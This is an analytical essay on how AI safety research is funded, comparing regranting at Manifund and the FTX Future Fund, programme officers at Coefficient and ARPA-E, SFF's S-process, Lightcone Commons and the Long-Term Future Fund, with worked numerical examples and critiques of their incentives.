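| How the person's power grows | Senior staff check less as they come to trust the person | Manifund tops up the budgets of people whose grants look promising; donors can add money for a regrantor they trust |

Manifund can refuse a regrant, but the announcement doesn't say on what grounds. Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund, wrote under one project that he was "excited to approve" it.

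### Programme officers

An investigator at Coefficient, usually a programme officer, starts with a conversation and a short written case. If senior staff are interested, the investigator looks into the project in depth, which takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, and then submits a longer case to a manager and the leadership. A separate legal entity makes the final decision and pays. Senior staff have the only veto that matters much, since more than 99.5 percent of the grants they approve go through.

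Coefficient once had a formula for how far a programme officer could depart from the views of senior staff. Toner described it in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, a March 2017 update from when the foundation was called Open Philanthropy. An officer giving away $10 million had to spend at least $5 million on grants that senior staff understood and supported. Up to $4 million could go to grants they might not support but could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The last $1 million could go to almost anything that passed basic checks for risks to the foundation. Coefficient's current description of its process mentions discretionary pools but gives no percentages.

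The argument for this freedom is that officers know more about the projects than their bosses do. *Projects, People and Processes*, an essay on how foundations make decisions, argues that officers who must persuade a less informed decision-maker often recommend grants that are easy to justify, which may not be the ones they think best. In AI safety, another year of funding for a well-known laboratory is easier to defend than a first grant to an unknown person with an odd idea. On this view, a foundation that lets officers find projects but not approve them wastes much of what they know.

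But the same freedom lets officers favour their friends. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff belong to, or have close personal ties with, the communities it funds. Those ties help staff judge grants but also create conflicts of interest.

### Overriding reviewers at ARPA-E

The most useful evidence on discretion comes from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the agency's head hires technical experts as programme directors for renewable three-year terms. Each designs a programme around a technical goal, such as a cheaper car battery, then calls for proposals and recommends which to fund. They must also recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. Outside experts score every full proposal, but programme directors can ignore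 the scores, and the agency's head nearly always accepts their recommendations.

This arrangement allowed Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, to compare the proposals ARPA-E funded with those that a ranking by average review score would have funded. They collected 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. ARPA-E had selected 31 percent of them. In a programme that funded nine projects, for example, they called a funded project "promoted" if its average score was not among the nine highest.

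Programme directors used the scores, but only loosely. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent were promoted, whereas about 69 percent would have been if directors had ignored the scores. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under strict ranking.

Among proposals with the same average score, programme directors also favoured those on which reviewers disagreed. A high score from one enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal, and a critic's low score did little harm once the highest score was taken into account. When the study excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, the preference for disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but the preference for proposals with an enthusiastic reviewer became stronger. Programme directors were also more likely to fund proposals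 that reviewers called creative, but the evidence for this is weaker because the study tested 15 words and only 2 percent of reviews used this one.

ARPA-E therefore funded some of the divisive proposals that are missing from studies of ordinary panels. The table compares promoted projects with the rest, controlling for programme, award size and type of organisation. The intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

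| Outcome by early 2016 | Share of all projects | Difference for promoted projects | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points | −20 to +25 |
| Commercial progress, such as private investment | 32% | +3.1 points | −14 to +20 |

Goldstein and Kearney's confidence intervals are too wide to support their conclusion that promoted projects did equally well on average. Promoted projects could have been as much as 20 percentage points less likely to publish, a gap of nearly half the average publication rate. When Goldstein and Kearney instead ranked proposals by their lowest score, promoted projects were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

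If the two groups did perform equally, programme directors may have spotted good projects that reviewers had underrated. Alternatively, the scores may have predicted so little that almost any low-scoring proposal would have done as well, in which case a lottery could have replaced the programme directors. Goldstein and Kearney couldn't tell which explanation was right, because they had no results for the proposals that ARPA-E turned down. They also measured only early signs of progress, whereas ARPA-E aims to transform the energy system over decades.

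ARPA-E resembles Coefficient more than Manifund. Its programme directors work full time, choose among competing proposals using expert reviews, and manage the projects afterwards. The average award in the study was $2.4 million. A regrantor typically has a few hours a month for the work, often learns of a project from a friend or colleague, and may have no rival proposals or reviews to compare it with. The study is therefore only weak evidence that part-timers can do without review scores, though it is decent evidence that experts can override them without obvious damage.

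Recorded scores also make it easier to check how funders use their discretion. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* gives one author's estimate that, in one sample, NIH institutes funded about 119 applications from white researchers that reviewers had ranked between the 35th and 59th percentiles, and none from Black researchers. Only about 1.5 percent of NIH applications come from Black researchers, so even-handed choices might have produced only about two such awards, and zero could be due to chance. Still, NIH's rankings make it possible to look for bias, which can't be done in the same way for regrantors because they don't rank applications or keep a list of the people they decided against.

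### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, tried regranting on a much larger scale in 2022. Its causes included AI safety, biosecurity and economic growth. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* introduced a first group of 21 regrantors, whose names the fund did not plan to publish. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that by April there were more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial.

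Regrantors had to come up with their own ideas for grants. The fund's staff screened each grant, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with the fund's charitable purpose, and could refuse it. They were less likely to approve money for organisations that other funders already supported. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the payment depended on whether the fund later backed the projects they had started. Unspent budgets expired at the end of the trial, and regrantors whose grants impressed the staff got more to give away.

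By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, including $11 million for AI. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, and 11 large grants accounted for $23 million of the total. The fund's own staff made 25 grants worth about $73 million.

Beckstead and colleagues were pleased with the trial. They thought they would have missed a majority of the regrants, and that the projects were about as good as those the fund had found in other ways. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call, not counting the regrantors' own time. The staff would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor's judgment. If these estimates are right, the regrantors' main contribution was finding projects.

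A funder might get most of that benefit more cheaply by asking well-connected people for leads. The Future Fund also gave more than 50 "grant recommenders" a quick form for suggesting grants but no budget, and it partly randomised who got a budget and who could only recommend. Comparing the two groups would have given the best evidence on whether people choose better when they control the money.

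The fund never published one. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, soon after the trial was due to end. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

Regranting did not cause any of this. Having many people choose grants protects researchers against one person's bad judgment, but not against the loss of the donor. A researcher looking for money in mid-2022 could have approached dozens of regrantors with different tastes, but all of their budgets depended on one company. Manifund raises money before its regrantors spend it, so they can at least make offers knowing the money is there.

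### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund looks for regrantors with good taste in projects, useful contacts and at least five hours a month to spare. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away about $2 million, with starting budgets of at least $100,000 each. They included Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Neel Nanda. Nanda is one of several regrantors over the years who have worked for AI companies. If all 13 put in five hours a month, that came to 780 hours over the year, worth about $62,000 at the Schmidt rate, or 3 percent of the money they gave away. Manifund also asks large donors for 5 percent towards its running costs.

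The programme is meant for small, quick grants to people in the regrantor's own network. Manifund is less keen on funding organisations that have raised more than $1 million, because larger funders should already know about them. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants for the 2025 cycle, which ran until mid-2026. The grants averaged about $14,000, but five projects got 43 percent of the money. Forethought, which studies how society might handle superintelligent AI, received the most, with $365,000 from five regrantors.

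Four regrantors gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum and a conference venue. Hobbhahn gave it about half of his remaining budget, though he noted that it was not the kind of thing he had meant to fund. Other regrantors supported Lightcone because it struggles to get money from the usual sources, which is a reasonable case for funding a well-known organisation.

Only some of the money went to experiments. Regrantors gave $41,000 for tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and $29,000 for work on isolating knowledge of weapons inside a model. They also gave $100,000 to develop a feature film about AI risk.

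For 2026, Manifund wants budgets to depend more on past results. If it raises $5 million, about 15 proven regrantors would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. It also plans to invite professional grantmakers from Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic, after mostly avoiding them in earlier years. Manifund argues that even professionals come across projects too small or too weird for their employers to fund.

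### Hits and poor fits

Manifund chose its best regrants with the help of a ranking by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The table lists the ones most relevant to empirical research.

| Recipient | Regrants | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 in 2023 | Started research on how structure forms inside models during training; later merged into Resolution |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 in 2023 | Changed from a game into a tool for studying the inside of models, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic use |
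| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 in 2023 | Spent six months on research and released SAE Lens, a widely used software library; now leads work on model transparency at UK AISI |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 in 2023 | Built early tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims, and grew to about 40 people |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 in 2024 | Became a standard test of hazardous knowledge, according to Manifund |

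The grants to Bloom and Neuronpedia are the most persuasive examples for their size. Bloom had been working independently for six months, and Neuronpedia had no earlier funding. Together, the two grants cost less than two months of a researcher's salary at the top of the range that other programmes offer career changers. Apollo is a weaker example, as Manifund concedes, because it already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF.

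The WMDP grant paid consultants to write about 3,600 questions on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers. Researchers use them to check whether unlearning methods remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A PhD student and an undergraduate ran the project, and most of the cost was experts' time. This is a good use for a regrant, since two students would struggle to win $190,000 from a panel that weighed track record heavily.

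Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, reviewed three regrants that seemed a poor fit for the programme:

- Epoch AI, a research group, got $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner for a confidential benchmark. Donors could not see what they were paying for, Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that the benchmark might help companies to build more capable models.
- Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a publication that the center was launching and that Hendrycks now edits.
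- SaferAI, a French policy group, got $100,000 from Adam Gleave. Richardson thought that it might be growing too fast for its managers. Gleave still supported the grant, partly because SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

These three grants came to $550,000, or roughly 18 percent of everything Manifund's regrantors had given before the 2025 cycle. Chen added that the grants were not necessarily bad, but that donors could have made them without a regrantor. Each was a large grant that a single busy person had made to an organisation that already had backers.

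Hendrycks objected to being on the list because AI Frontiers was two weeks old. He suggested judging his earlier WMDP grant instead, since it was similar and had had more time to show results. That is fair, and Manifund now counts WMDP among its successes. But donors who admire Hendrycks's own projects can fund them directly, so such grants add little to what donors could do themselves, even though a regrantor may know more than anyone else about a project they are close to.

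### Did one grant repay the programme?

Manifund (2026) claims that the Timaeus grant alone "would more than pay back" its entire regranting budget to date, $5.2 million. It treats the grant as if it were an investment in a startup:

1. Resolution, into which Timaeus merged, received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 percent of that, or $32 million.
2. Timaeus had raised $599,700 in 2023, and $32 million is about 53 times as much.
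3. The regrantors' $143,000 would therefore have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million.

In other words, the regrantors provided 24 percent of Timaeus's money in 2023 and get 24 percent of the credit for its share of the Resolution grant. If that share is s, their stake is worth

s × $160 million × ($143,200 / $599,700) ≈ s × $38.2 million

The stake exceeds $5.2 million if s is above about 14 percent. Manifund chose 20 percent as a cautious figure. Roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from UK AISI, but Manifund acknowledged that co-founder Geoffrey Irving might deserve a lot of the credit. Manifund was guessing at why Coefficient made the grant, and only Coefficient could say how good the guess is.

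The startup comparison also contains a mistake. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of its "impact equity" every year, but in a startup, each new round of investment shrinks the share that earlier investors hold. Timaeus raised money again in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so if it sold a fraction e each time, the regrantors would keep only (1 − e)³ of their original share. The table shows the effect on the value of their stake.

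| Timaeus's share of the Resolution grant | Manifund's method | If later investors buy 20 percent each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8m | $2.0m |
| 20% | $7.6m | $3.9m |
| 50% | $19.1m | $9.8m |

At Manifund's own 20 percent, the claim fails once investors buy more than about 12 percent a year.

A more basic problem with using later funding as a measure of success is that a grant is a cost. Coefficient will spend the $160 million on Resolution in the hope of getting research that is worth more than that. Without Resolution, Coefficient could have spent the money on something else, probably nearly as good, and the gain from having Resolution is only the difference between the two. Later funding shows that an informed funder was impressed, but not that the research succeeded. It also favours expensive work over cheap work, so Bloom's software library would look like a minor success.

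Richardson thought that even without the regrants, Timaeus would probably have received its later funding, which included several hundred thousand dollars from SFF a few months afterwards. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said the early money let research start months sooner. He also believed the regrantors' public support had helped persuade SFF. The main regrantor, Evan Hubinger, had been Hoogland's mentor, so his backing gave other funders information they could not easily have got themselves.

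If there was a 10 percent chance that Timaeus would have failed without the regrants, and $32 million will achieve 10 percent more at Resolution than it would have elsewhere, the regrants' expected contribution is $320,000 plus the value of the earlier start. That is more than twice their cost, which would make them very good grants. Resolution would have to achieve about 2.6 times as much per dollar as Coefficient's next-best option for the contribution to reach $5.2 million at the same 10 percent chance. An exceptional laboratory might do that, but nobody can know yet whether Resolution will.

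Manifund chose its winner after the fact, but this weakens the comparison less than one might expect, because Manifund compares the gain from that one grant with the cost of all the grants, including the failures. If the $7.6 million figure were right, the programme would have paid for itself even if every other project had achieved nothing, provided none did serious harm.

The win is weak evidence for more regranting, although Manifund uses it to raise money for that purpose. Manifund replies to sceptics that giving is "hits-based", meaning that a few huge successes provide most of the value, so a few examples can prove a programme's worth. This is a good reason not to judge regrantors by their typical grant, but it also means there is very little evidence to go on. One win of this size among 201 projects is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36. At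 the bottom of that range, a donor who funded another 201 projects would almost certainly get no such win.

Funders can also take counterfactual reasoning too far. If each avoids projects that another might fund, good projects are delayed. Chen remembers this happening with Timaeus and Apollo, which all the regrantors admired but none wanted to fund from their own budget. One remedy is for a large funder to reimburse whoever paid first, as SFF's Speculation Grants and Lightcone Commons do in different ways.

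### First grants and last grants

Manifund's better argument for trusting part-timers with donors' money is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a full-time grantmaker's last $100,000. Most researchers know a few talented people who need money, while a professional who has already funded the best projects within reach has to move on to weaker ones. The claim is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

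The argument also counts against giving regrantors large budgets, since a regrantor's second $100,000 should be less well spent than the first. A funder with $5 million might do better to give $100,000 each to 50 people than $500,000 each to ten, as long as it can find 50 people with good judgment who will use the money. The Future Fund's experience suggests that many regrantors will not use the money they are given.

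Professionals may also neglect small grants. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) let its programme officers make small exploratory grants without outside review. In *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, Wagner and Alexander (2013) counted 4,972 of these grants, averaging about $54,000. Officers could commit up to 5 percent of the agency's funds this way, but a 2001 review found that they had used only about 0.6 percent. Wagner and Alexander linked more than 10 percent of the projects to transformative results, though they had no control group. They took such a high rate as a sign that officers were still avoiding risk.

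The Federation of American Scientists, drawing on conversations with NSF staff, says the money is unspent because officers have trouble making time for small grants while they are handling larger ones with higher stakes. The same is probably true at Coefficient, which is short of grantmakers and whose average grant in 2025 was $1.8 million. A project that needs $14,000 often has no realistic alternative to a regrantor, so a regrantor can be useful without being as good as a professional grantmaker.

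Letting people decide alone also changes which projects get money, because a project needs only one supporter. Suppose 13 regrantors all consider an unusual but excellent idea, and each has a 20 percent chance of seeing its merit. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one will fund it is about 95 percent, whereas a panel that required a majority would almost always reject it. This is the best feature of regranting. ARPA-E programme directors similarly favour proposals with one enthusiast.

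The same arithmetic raises the chance that a dangerous project gets funded. If each of the 13 regrantors independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one will fund it is about 49 percent. With 100 regrantors, it is over 99 percent. Such a mistake could be worse than wasting $14,000 on a dull experiment, because a grant for misuse research could pay someone to publish working instructions for an attack.

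Regrantors should therefore decide alone on most grants, but not all. Hazardous projects need the same safety check they would need before a lottery, done by someone other than the regrantor who proposed the grant. A grant to the regrantor's own organisation should require a second regrantor to contribute from their own budget. This would add little difficulty for a good project and would show donors that someone else believed in it.

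## Pooled funds with several evaluators

In a pooled fund, several evaluators study the same applications and argue about them, then each directs part of the shared money. Pooled funds try to avoid the problems of two other methods. A panel that averages its reviewers' scores rejects most ideas that only one reviewer likes, while a regrantor can back such an idea alone but may have no second opinion on it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) developed the best-known method for pooled funds, the S-process (S for "simulation"), and Lightcone Commons runs a newer version of it.

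### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes most of the procedure. SFF's evaluators, called recommenders, state how much good each successive dollar would do rather than proposing grant sizes. Those estimates then determine the grant sizes.

1. For each application they assess, evaluators draw a curve showing the value of the next dollar. It usually falls as the project gets more money.
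2. Evaluators discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much it values letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's algorithm takes turns distributing money from each evaluator's share, guided by that evaluator's curves.
5. The funder can simulate other ways of dividing its trust, and makes final adjustments.

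Suppose a funder divides $120,000 equally between two evaluators, Ana and Ben. They are judging a jailbreak test (which checks whether prompts can get past a model's safeguards), a lie detector for models, and a long shot that Ana considers worthless. The table shows how much each evaluator values the first dollar given to each project. Every value above zero falls by 1 for each $20,000 the project receives, whoever gives it.

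| Project | Ana's value | Ben's value | Average | Grant if evaluators take turns | Grant if the funder averages the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak test | 10 | 7 | 8.5 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Lie detector | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Long shot | 0 | 8 | 4 | $60,000 | $0 |

When they take turns, Ana gives the first $20,000 to the jailbreak test. Ana then values another dollar there at 9, the same as for the lie detector, so Ana splits the remaining $40,000 equally between the two. Ben gives everything to the long shot. Ben likes the jailbreak test too, but by the time the long shot has become less attractive, Ana has already paid for the most valuable part of the test.

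If the funder averages the two sets of curves instead, the long shot gets nothing, because its average value per dollar starts at 4 and the money runs out while another dollar to either of the other projects still has an average value of 5. The funder would have made the same grants by giving Ana the whole $120,000 and ignoring Ben.

Taking turns also removes a reason to exaggerate. If Ben doubled every number, Ben's order of preference would stay the same, and so would the grants. Under simple averaging, the doubled numbers would count for more and the long shot would get about $14,000.

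SFF also uses some averaging, through its Synthetic Mean Recommender. This is a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone's, adjusted to give each person equal influence. In 2025 it accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended. Twelve people directed the rest, six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness tracks.

Some of the 2025 grants resemble Ben's long shot. PIBBSS, a research organisation, got $1,014,000, of which the three Freedom evaluators recommended $1,002,000 and the six Main evaluators $12,000. FAR.AI was closer to a consensus choice, with $676,000 of its $919,000 coming from the synthetic average. These figures combine several people's recommendations, so they don't prove that any grant had only one supporter. Evaluators in one track may also have added little to a project they liked because others had already funded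 it.

Some of the money is also conditional. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, including $994,000 of PIBBSS's grant, which SFF pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted a pledge because they would have to attract outside money.

### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended 115 grants to 114 organisations in its main 2026 round, which had two funders, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. The table compares SFF's estimates with the results Manifund recorded.

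| Source of recommendation | Evaluators | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $10–20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic average | – | No separate estimate | $10.40m |
| Total | 12 | $14–28m | $63.13m |

Three people therefore directed about half of the money, nearly eight times SFF's highest estimate for their track. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when Freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million against an estimate of $2–4 million. This is partly how the S-process should work, because funders decide whom to trust after reading the evaluations. But the estimates would have given applicants a poor idea of how much money was available and which evaluators mattered most.

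One of the 2026 evaluators published a long complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal*, before the funders had made their decisions. SFF had told evaluators they would need only 30 hours, but the required work took much longer. One task was to score their interest in each of 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. The software had bugs, and the applications were so long that the evaluator probably read none in full. Many other evaluators relied on AI summaries.

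The most serious complaint was about the curves. One experienced evaluator's curves assigned no value to giving any applicant more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed some of them after the complainant objected. Another evaluator, who thought the complaint might be about their own curves, said the curves had made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the criticism. The complainant also suspected that several people had left the settings for matching pledges at their defaults. The algorithm treats defaults the same as deliberate choices, so such errors can change grants without anybody noticing.

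SFF's organisers replied that evaluators had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they divided the deeper investigations among themselves. Even so, 50 opinions in 30 hours leaves 36 minutes for each, without allowing time for skimming or meetings. A bug that made the skimming task impossible to complete affected three proposals, and SFF fixed it within a day of hearing about it. SFF resisted shortening its form because it expected a shorter one to attract more low-effort applications. The complainant still liked the basic idea of the S-process and guessed that SFF's grants achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

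Ethan Ashkie runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that operates the process. In September, he acknowledged that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty", delays and a backlash from some evaluators, Manifund reports. SFC had also declined to facilitate some grants that evaluators recommended. It says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

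SFC responded by setting up an Advisory Organizations Panel to give opinions on disputed grants. Nine organisations joined by invitation, and SFC asked them to review 30 to 35 proposals and, for each, give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. SFC says the panel has no power to approve or veto grants, and that it wrongly implied otherwise in earlier messages.

A second opinion on a possibly harmful grant is a good idea, since the S-process makes it easy for one enthusiast to fund a project that everyone else thinks is dangerous. But SFC has named only four of the nine members: the Center for AI Safety, CHAI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All except CHAI received money in SFF's 2025 round. These three may therefore be judging organisations that compete with them for the same money, and applicants can't check the five unnamed members for conflicts of interest. Publishing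 the names and requiring members to withdraw from cases where they have a conflict would fix much of this.

### Splitting the bill at Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons asks evaluators for a priority order instead of a set of curves. Ben's order might give the first $20,000 to the long shot, split the next $40,000 equally between the long shot and the jailbreak test, and split the rest equally among all three projects. Funders write similar orders for evaluators, projects, or a mixture of the two.

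When two funders want the same project, Lightcone Commons splits the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If one wants a project to have $100,000 and the other wants it to have $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. If they are giving $10 million and $5 million in the round, they would pay about $67,000 and $33,000 of the shared part.

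The platform applies the same rule to evaluators. Suppose Ana's order puts $20,000 into the jailbreak test and then splits the rest equally between that test and the lie detector. The jailbreak test would get $47,500, the lie detector $27,500 and the long shot $45,000. Ben would pay $12,500 towards the jailbreak test and $2,500 towards the lie detector, both of which Ana paid for alone when they took turns. Most of Ben's money would still go to the long shot, but he would no longer benefit from Ana's spending on the other two projects without contributing to them.

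This works only if people are honest about what they want. Ben could list only the long shot, which would then get $60,000 again. Lightcone Commons makes such behaviour easier to spot by showing evaluators' orders to everyone on the platform by default. When a funder changes its allocation at the end of a round, the others can change theirs too, and the round closes only once all of them approve. They must then pay within two months or lose the right to take part again.

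The platform suits donors who have money but no staff. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, suggests that a donor could decide in two or three hours if they bring an evaluator they trust, about 10 hours if they choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about 50 if they choose projects directly. Small specialist funds can use it too. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, ran its first round by email and gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. It is moving its second round onto the platform.

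If funders had directed all of the expected $45 million first round through Lightcone's 15 evaluators at the full rate, the evaluators' 2 percent fee would have averaged $60,000 each. That is generous for a job that requires at least 60 to 80 hours in the first round, and should attract people who would not evaluate grants for free. But it also rewards evaluators for attracting money, so they may recommend what funders already like. A fixed fee per round would avoid this, though it would pay the same for careless work as for careful work.

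Lightcone Commons does not let evaluators or funders veto one another's grants. It can refuse to handle a payment, but the funder could still pay directly. The no-veto rule protects unpopular research, and SFF's troubles in 2026 show how messy vetoes can be. But it is a poor rule for hazardous misuse research, because an evaluator who knows why an experiment is dangerous can only try to persuade the funder not to pay for it.

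### Fast grants between rounds

Both systems let individuals make grants without waiting for a round. At SFF, about 40 people called Speculators each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for Speculation Grants. According to Manifund, their combined budget has grown from $4 million when the programme started to about $20 million. SFF's organisers wrote in their reply to *SFF is very suboptimal* that Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026.

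The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) counts a Speculation Grant towards the amount its evaluators later recommend. By SFF's figures, Speculators in the 2025 round had already paid $6.74 million to organisations that the evaluators went on to support, and only $0.59 million of this exceeded the final recommendations. These figures leave out Speculation Grants to applicants whom the evaluators rejected, so they don't measure how often Speculators backed the wrong project.

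Speculators also largely control access to the main round, since nearly every application that reaches the evaluators already has a Speculation Grant. About 200 proposals reached them in 2026, and SFF recommended 115 grants, so an applicant who got that far had a better than even chance of being recommended for one. The harder step may be persuading one Speculator. Evaluators can add applications that no Speculator has backed, but Habryka would not advise relying on this. He removed the requirement for a Speculator's backing from Lightcone Commons.

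Lightcone's equivalent of a Speculator is a direct grantor, whom a funder invites to make immediate grants from a personal budget. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 of the new money goes back into the grantor's budget. A grantor who starts with $100,000 and recovers 80 percent of each round's grants can eventually give away $500,000, compared with $200,000 if only half comes back.

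Reimbursement gives good forecasters more money to spend and spares them the full cost of grants they paid for first. But it rewards grantors for predicting what the evaluators will like, not for finding what the evaluators have missed. Lightcone Commons encourages funders to reimburse part of a grant that nearly succeeded in the round, and to give more money to grantors whose projects turn out well. Funders will need to do both if they want direct grantors to take risks on strange projects.

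### Part-time researchers and full-time staff

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations from many people, and a small group of managers chose the grants. The managers spent most of their working time on the sort of work they were funding, such as technical research or running organisations. Between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each.

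Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons for closing it. Other funders had started making many grants in the same area, and the managers thought they could do more good elsewhere. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons. Parikh also doubted that a shortage of evaluators' hours was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. Parikh thought the field had a greater need for people who notice important ideas that others have underrated, and that full-time grantmaking leaves little time to develop such ideas.

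This conflicts with Muehlhauser's claim that AI safety is short of grantmakers, but the two claims are partly about different jobs. Muehlhauser works at Coefficient, whose grants are far larger than the LTFF's were. Parikh agreed that a fund making many small grants benefits from dedicated staff, who can get through the applications and coordinate with the people making payments. Part-timers are less dependable for this work. The LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, according to Manifund.

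The legal work was another burden. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that has to show that its money serves charitable purposes. Most of the LTFF's grants fitted within the charity's rules, but many of those that excited Parikh most did not, because they went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to political advocacy. Such grants took a disproportionate amount of time and put the charity at risk, and Parikh began to avoid considering some of them. A manager's choice of which applications to consider may therefore matter more than the final decision, and a published list of grants would not show which applications were avoided.

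The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who used to lead AI grantmaking at Astralis. It began with about $1 million and makes early-stage grants to individuals and organisations. Lundin's team argues that the field has plenty of training programmes but too few organisations to employ the people they train, and that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens. The fund's model is the Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund that raised much more money after it got a full-time leader and a new team.

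That example only modestly supports using full-time staff, because a fund can grow without choosing better grants. The new fund also belongs to the same charity as the old one, so it will face the same legal questions, although the charity is working on faster procedures. The new fund has not yet published any grants to compare with the LTFF's. A sensible arrangement would have full-time staff handle applications, legal checks and payments, and would pay working researchers for a few hours' advice on the projects they understand best. Parikh is staying on as an adviser, which is a first step toward this arrangement.

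### Open comments and herding

grantmaking.ai ran a simpler pool with $1 million from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi. Of its 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91 and screened out 143, Manifund reports. The other 347 were neither good enough for an endorsement nor bad enough for an early rejection. Funding all 91 endorsed projects at the average grant of $30,303 would have cost about $2.8 million, so the round ran out of money well before it ran out of projects that reviewers liked. The organisers published a retrospective in August 2026 in which they said they had many ideas for the future but needed time to settle their plans. They have not announced a second round.

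Some of this effort may still be useful, because Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the LTFF, so an applicant can reach several funders without writing a new proposal for each. Sharing opinions along with applications is riskier. On Manifund everything is public, and on Lightcone Commons evaluators can normally see one another's priorities. A critical comment can prevent a bad grant, but it can also lead to herding, in which people adopt the first opinion they read.

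Herding makes extra evaluators less useful. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five independent reviews, each as reliable as those at the Research Council of Norway, would have an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.60. If all five reviewers had read the same comment and their errors had a correlation of 0.5 as a result, the ICC would be only 0.33, lower than for two independent reviews.

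Evaluators influencing each other can do even more harm in the S-process, because it depends on people who disagree with the rest. Suppose Ben reads Ana's dismissive comment about the long shot and lowers its value from 8 to 6. When they take turns allocating money, its grant falls from $60,000 to about $33,000. That is an improvement if Ana has found a real flaw, but not if Ben only wanted to avoid arguing with someone better known.

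Platforms could reduce the problem by having evaluators enter their first numbers privately, then discuss the projects and revise. Keeping both sets of numbers would take almost no extra work. A funder could then see who had changed their minds and ask why, and could later check whether the first or the revised numbers better predicted which projects succeeded.

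## The time from application to payment

Before receiving any money, a researcher with an idea for an experiment has to wait for a funder to open a call, write the application, wait for a decision, and wait for the payment. Most funders publish a time only for the decision, so a programme can look much faster than it is.

The longest wait can be for a call to open. SFF holds its main round once a year, and its 2026 results came 161 days after the April deadline. At that pace, someone who thinks of a project the day after a deadline would wait more than 17 months for an answer, and the average wait for ideas that come at random times would be about 11 months. Speculation Grants exist partly to shorten this wait. Schmidt Sciences had no AI safety call open at the start of November and does not accept unsolicited proposals, according to Manifund. Lightcone Commons accepts applications at any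 time but decides in rounds. It now hopes to hold a round every month, which Habryka expects would cut the average decision time to two or three weeks.

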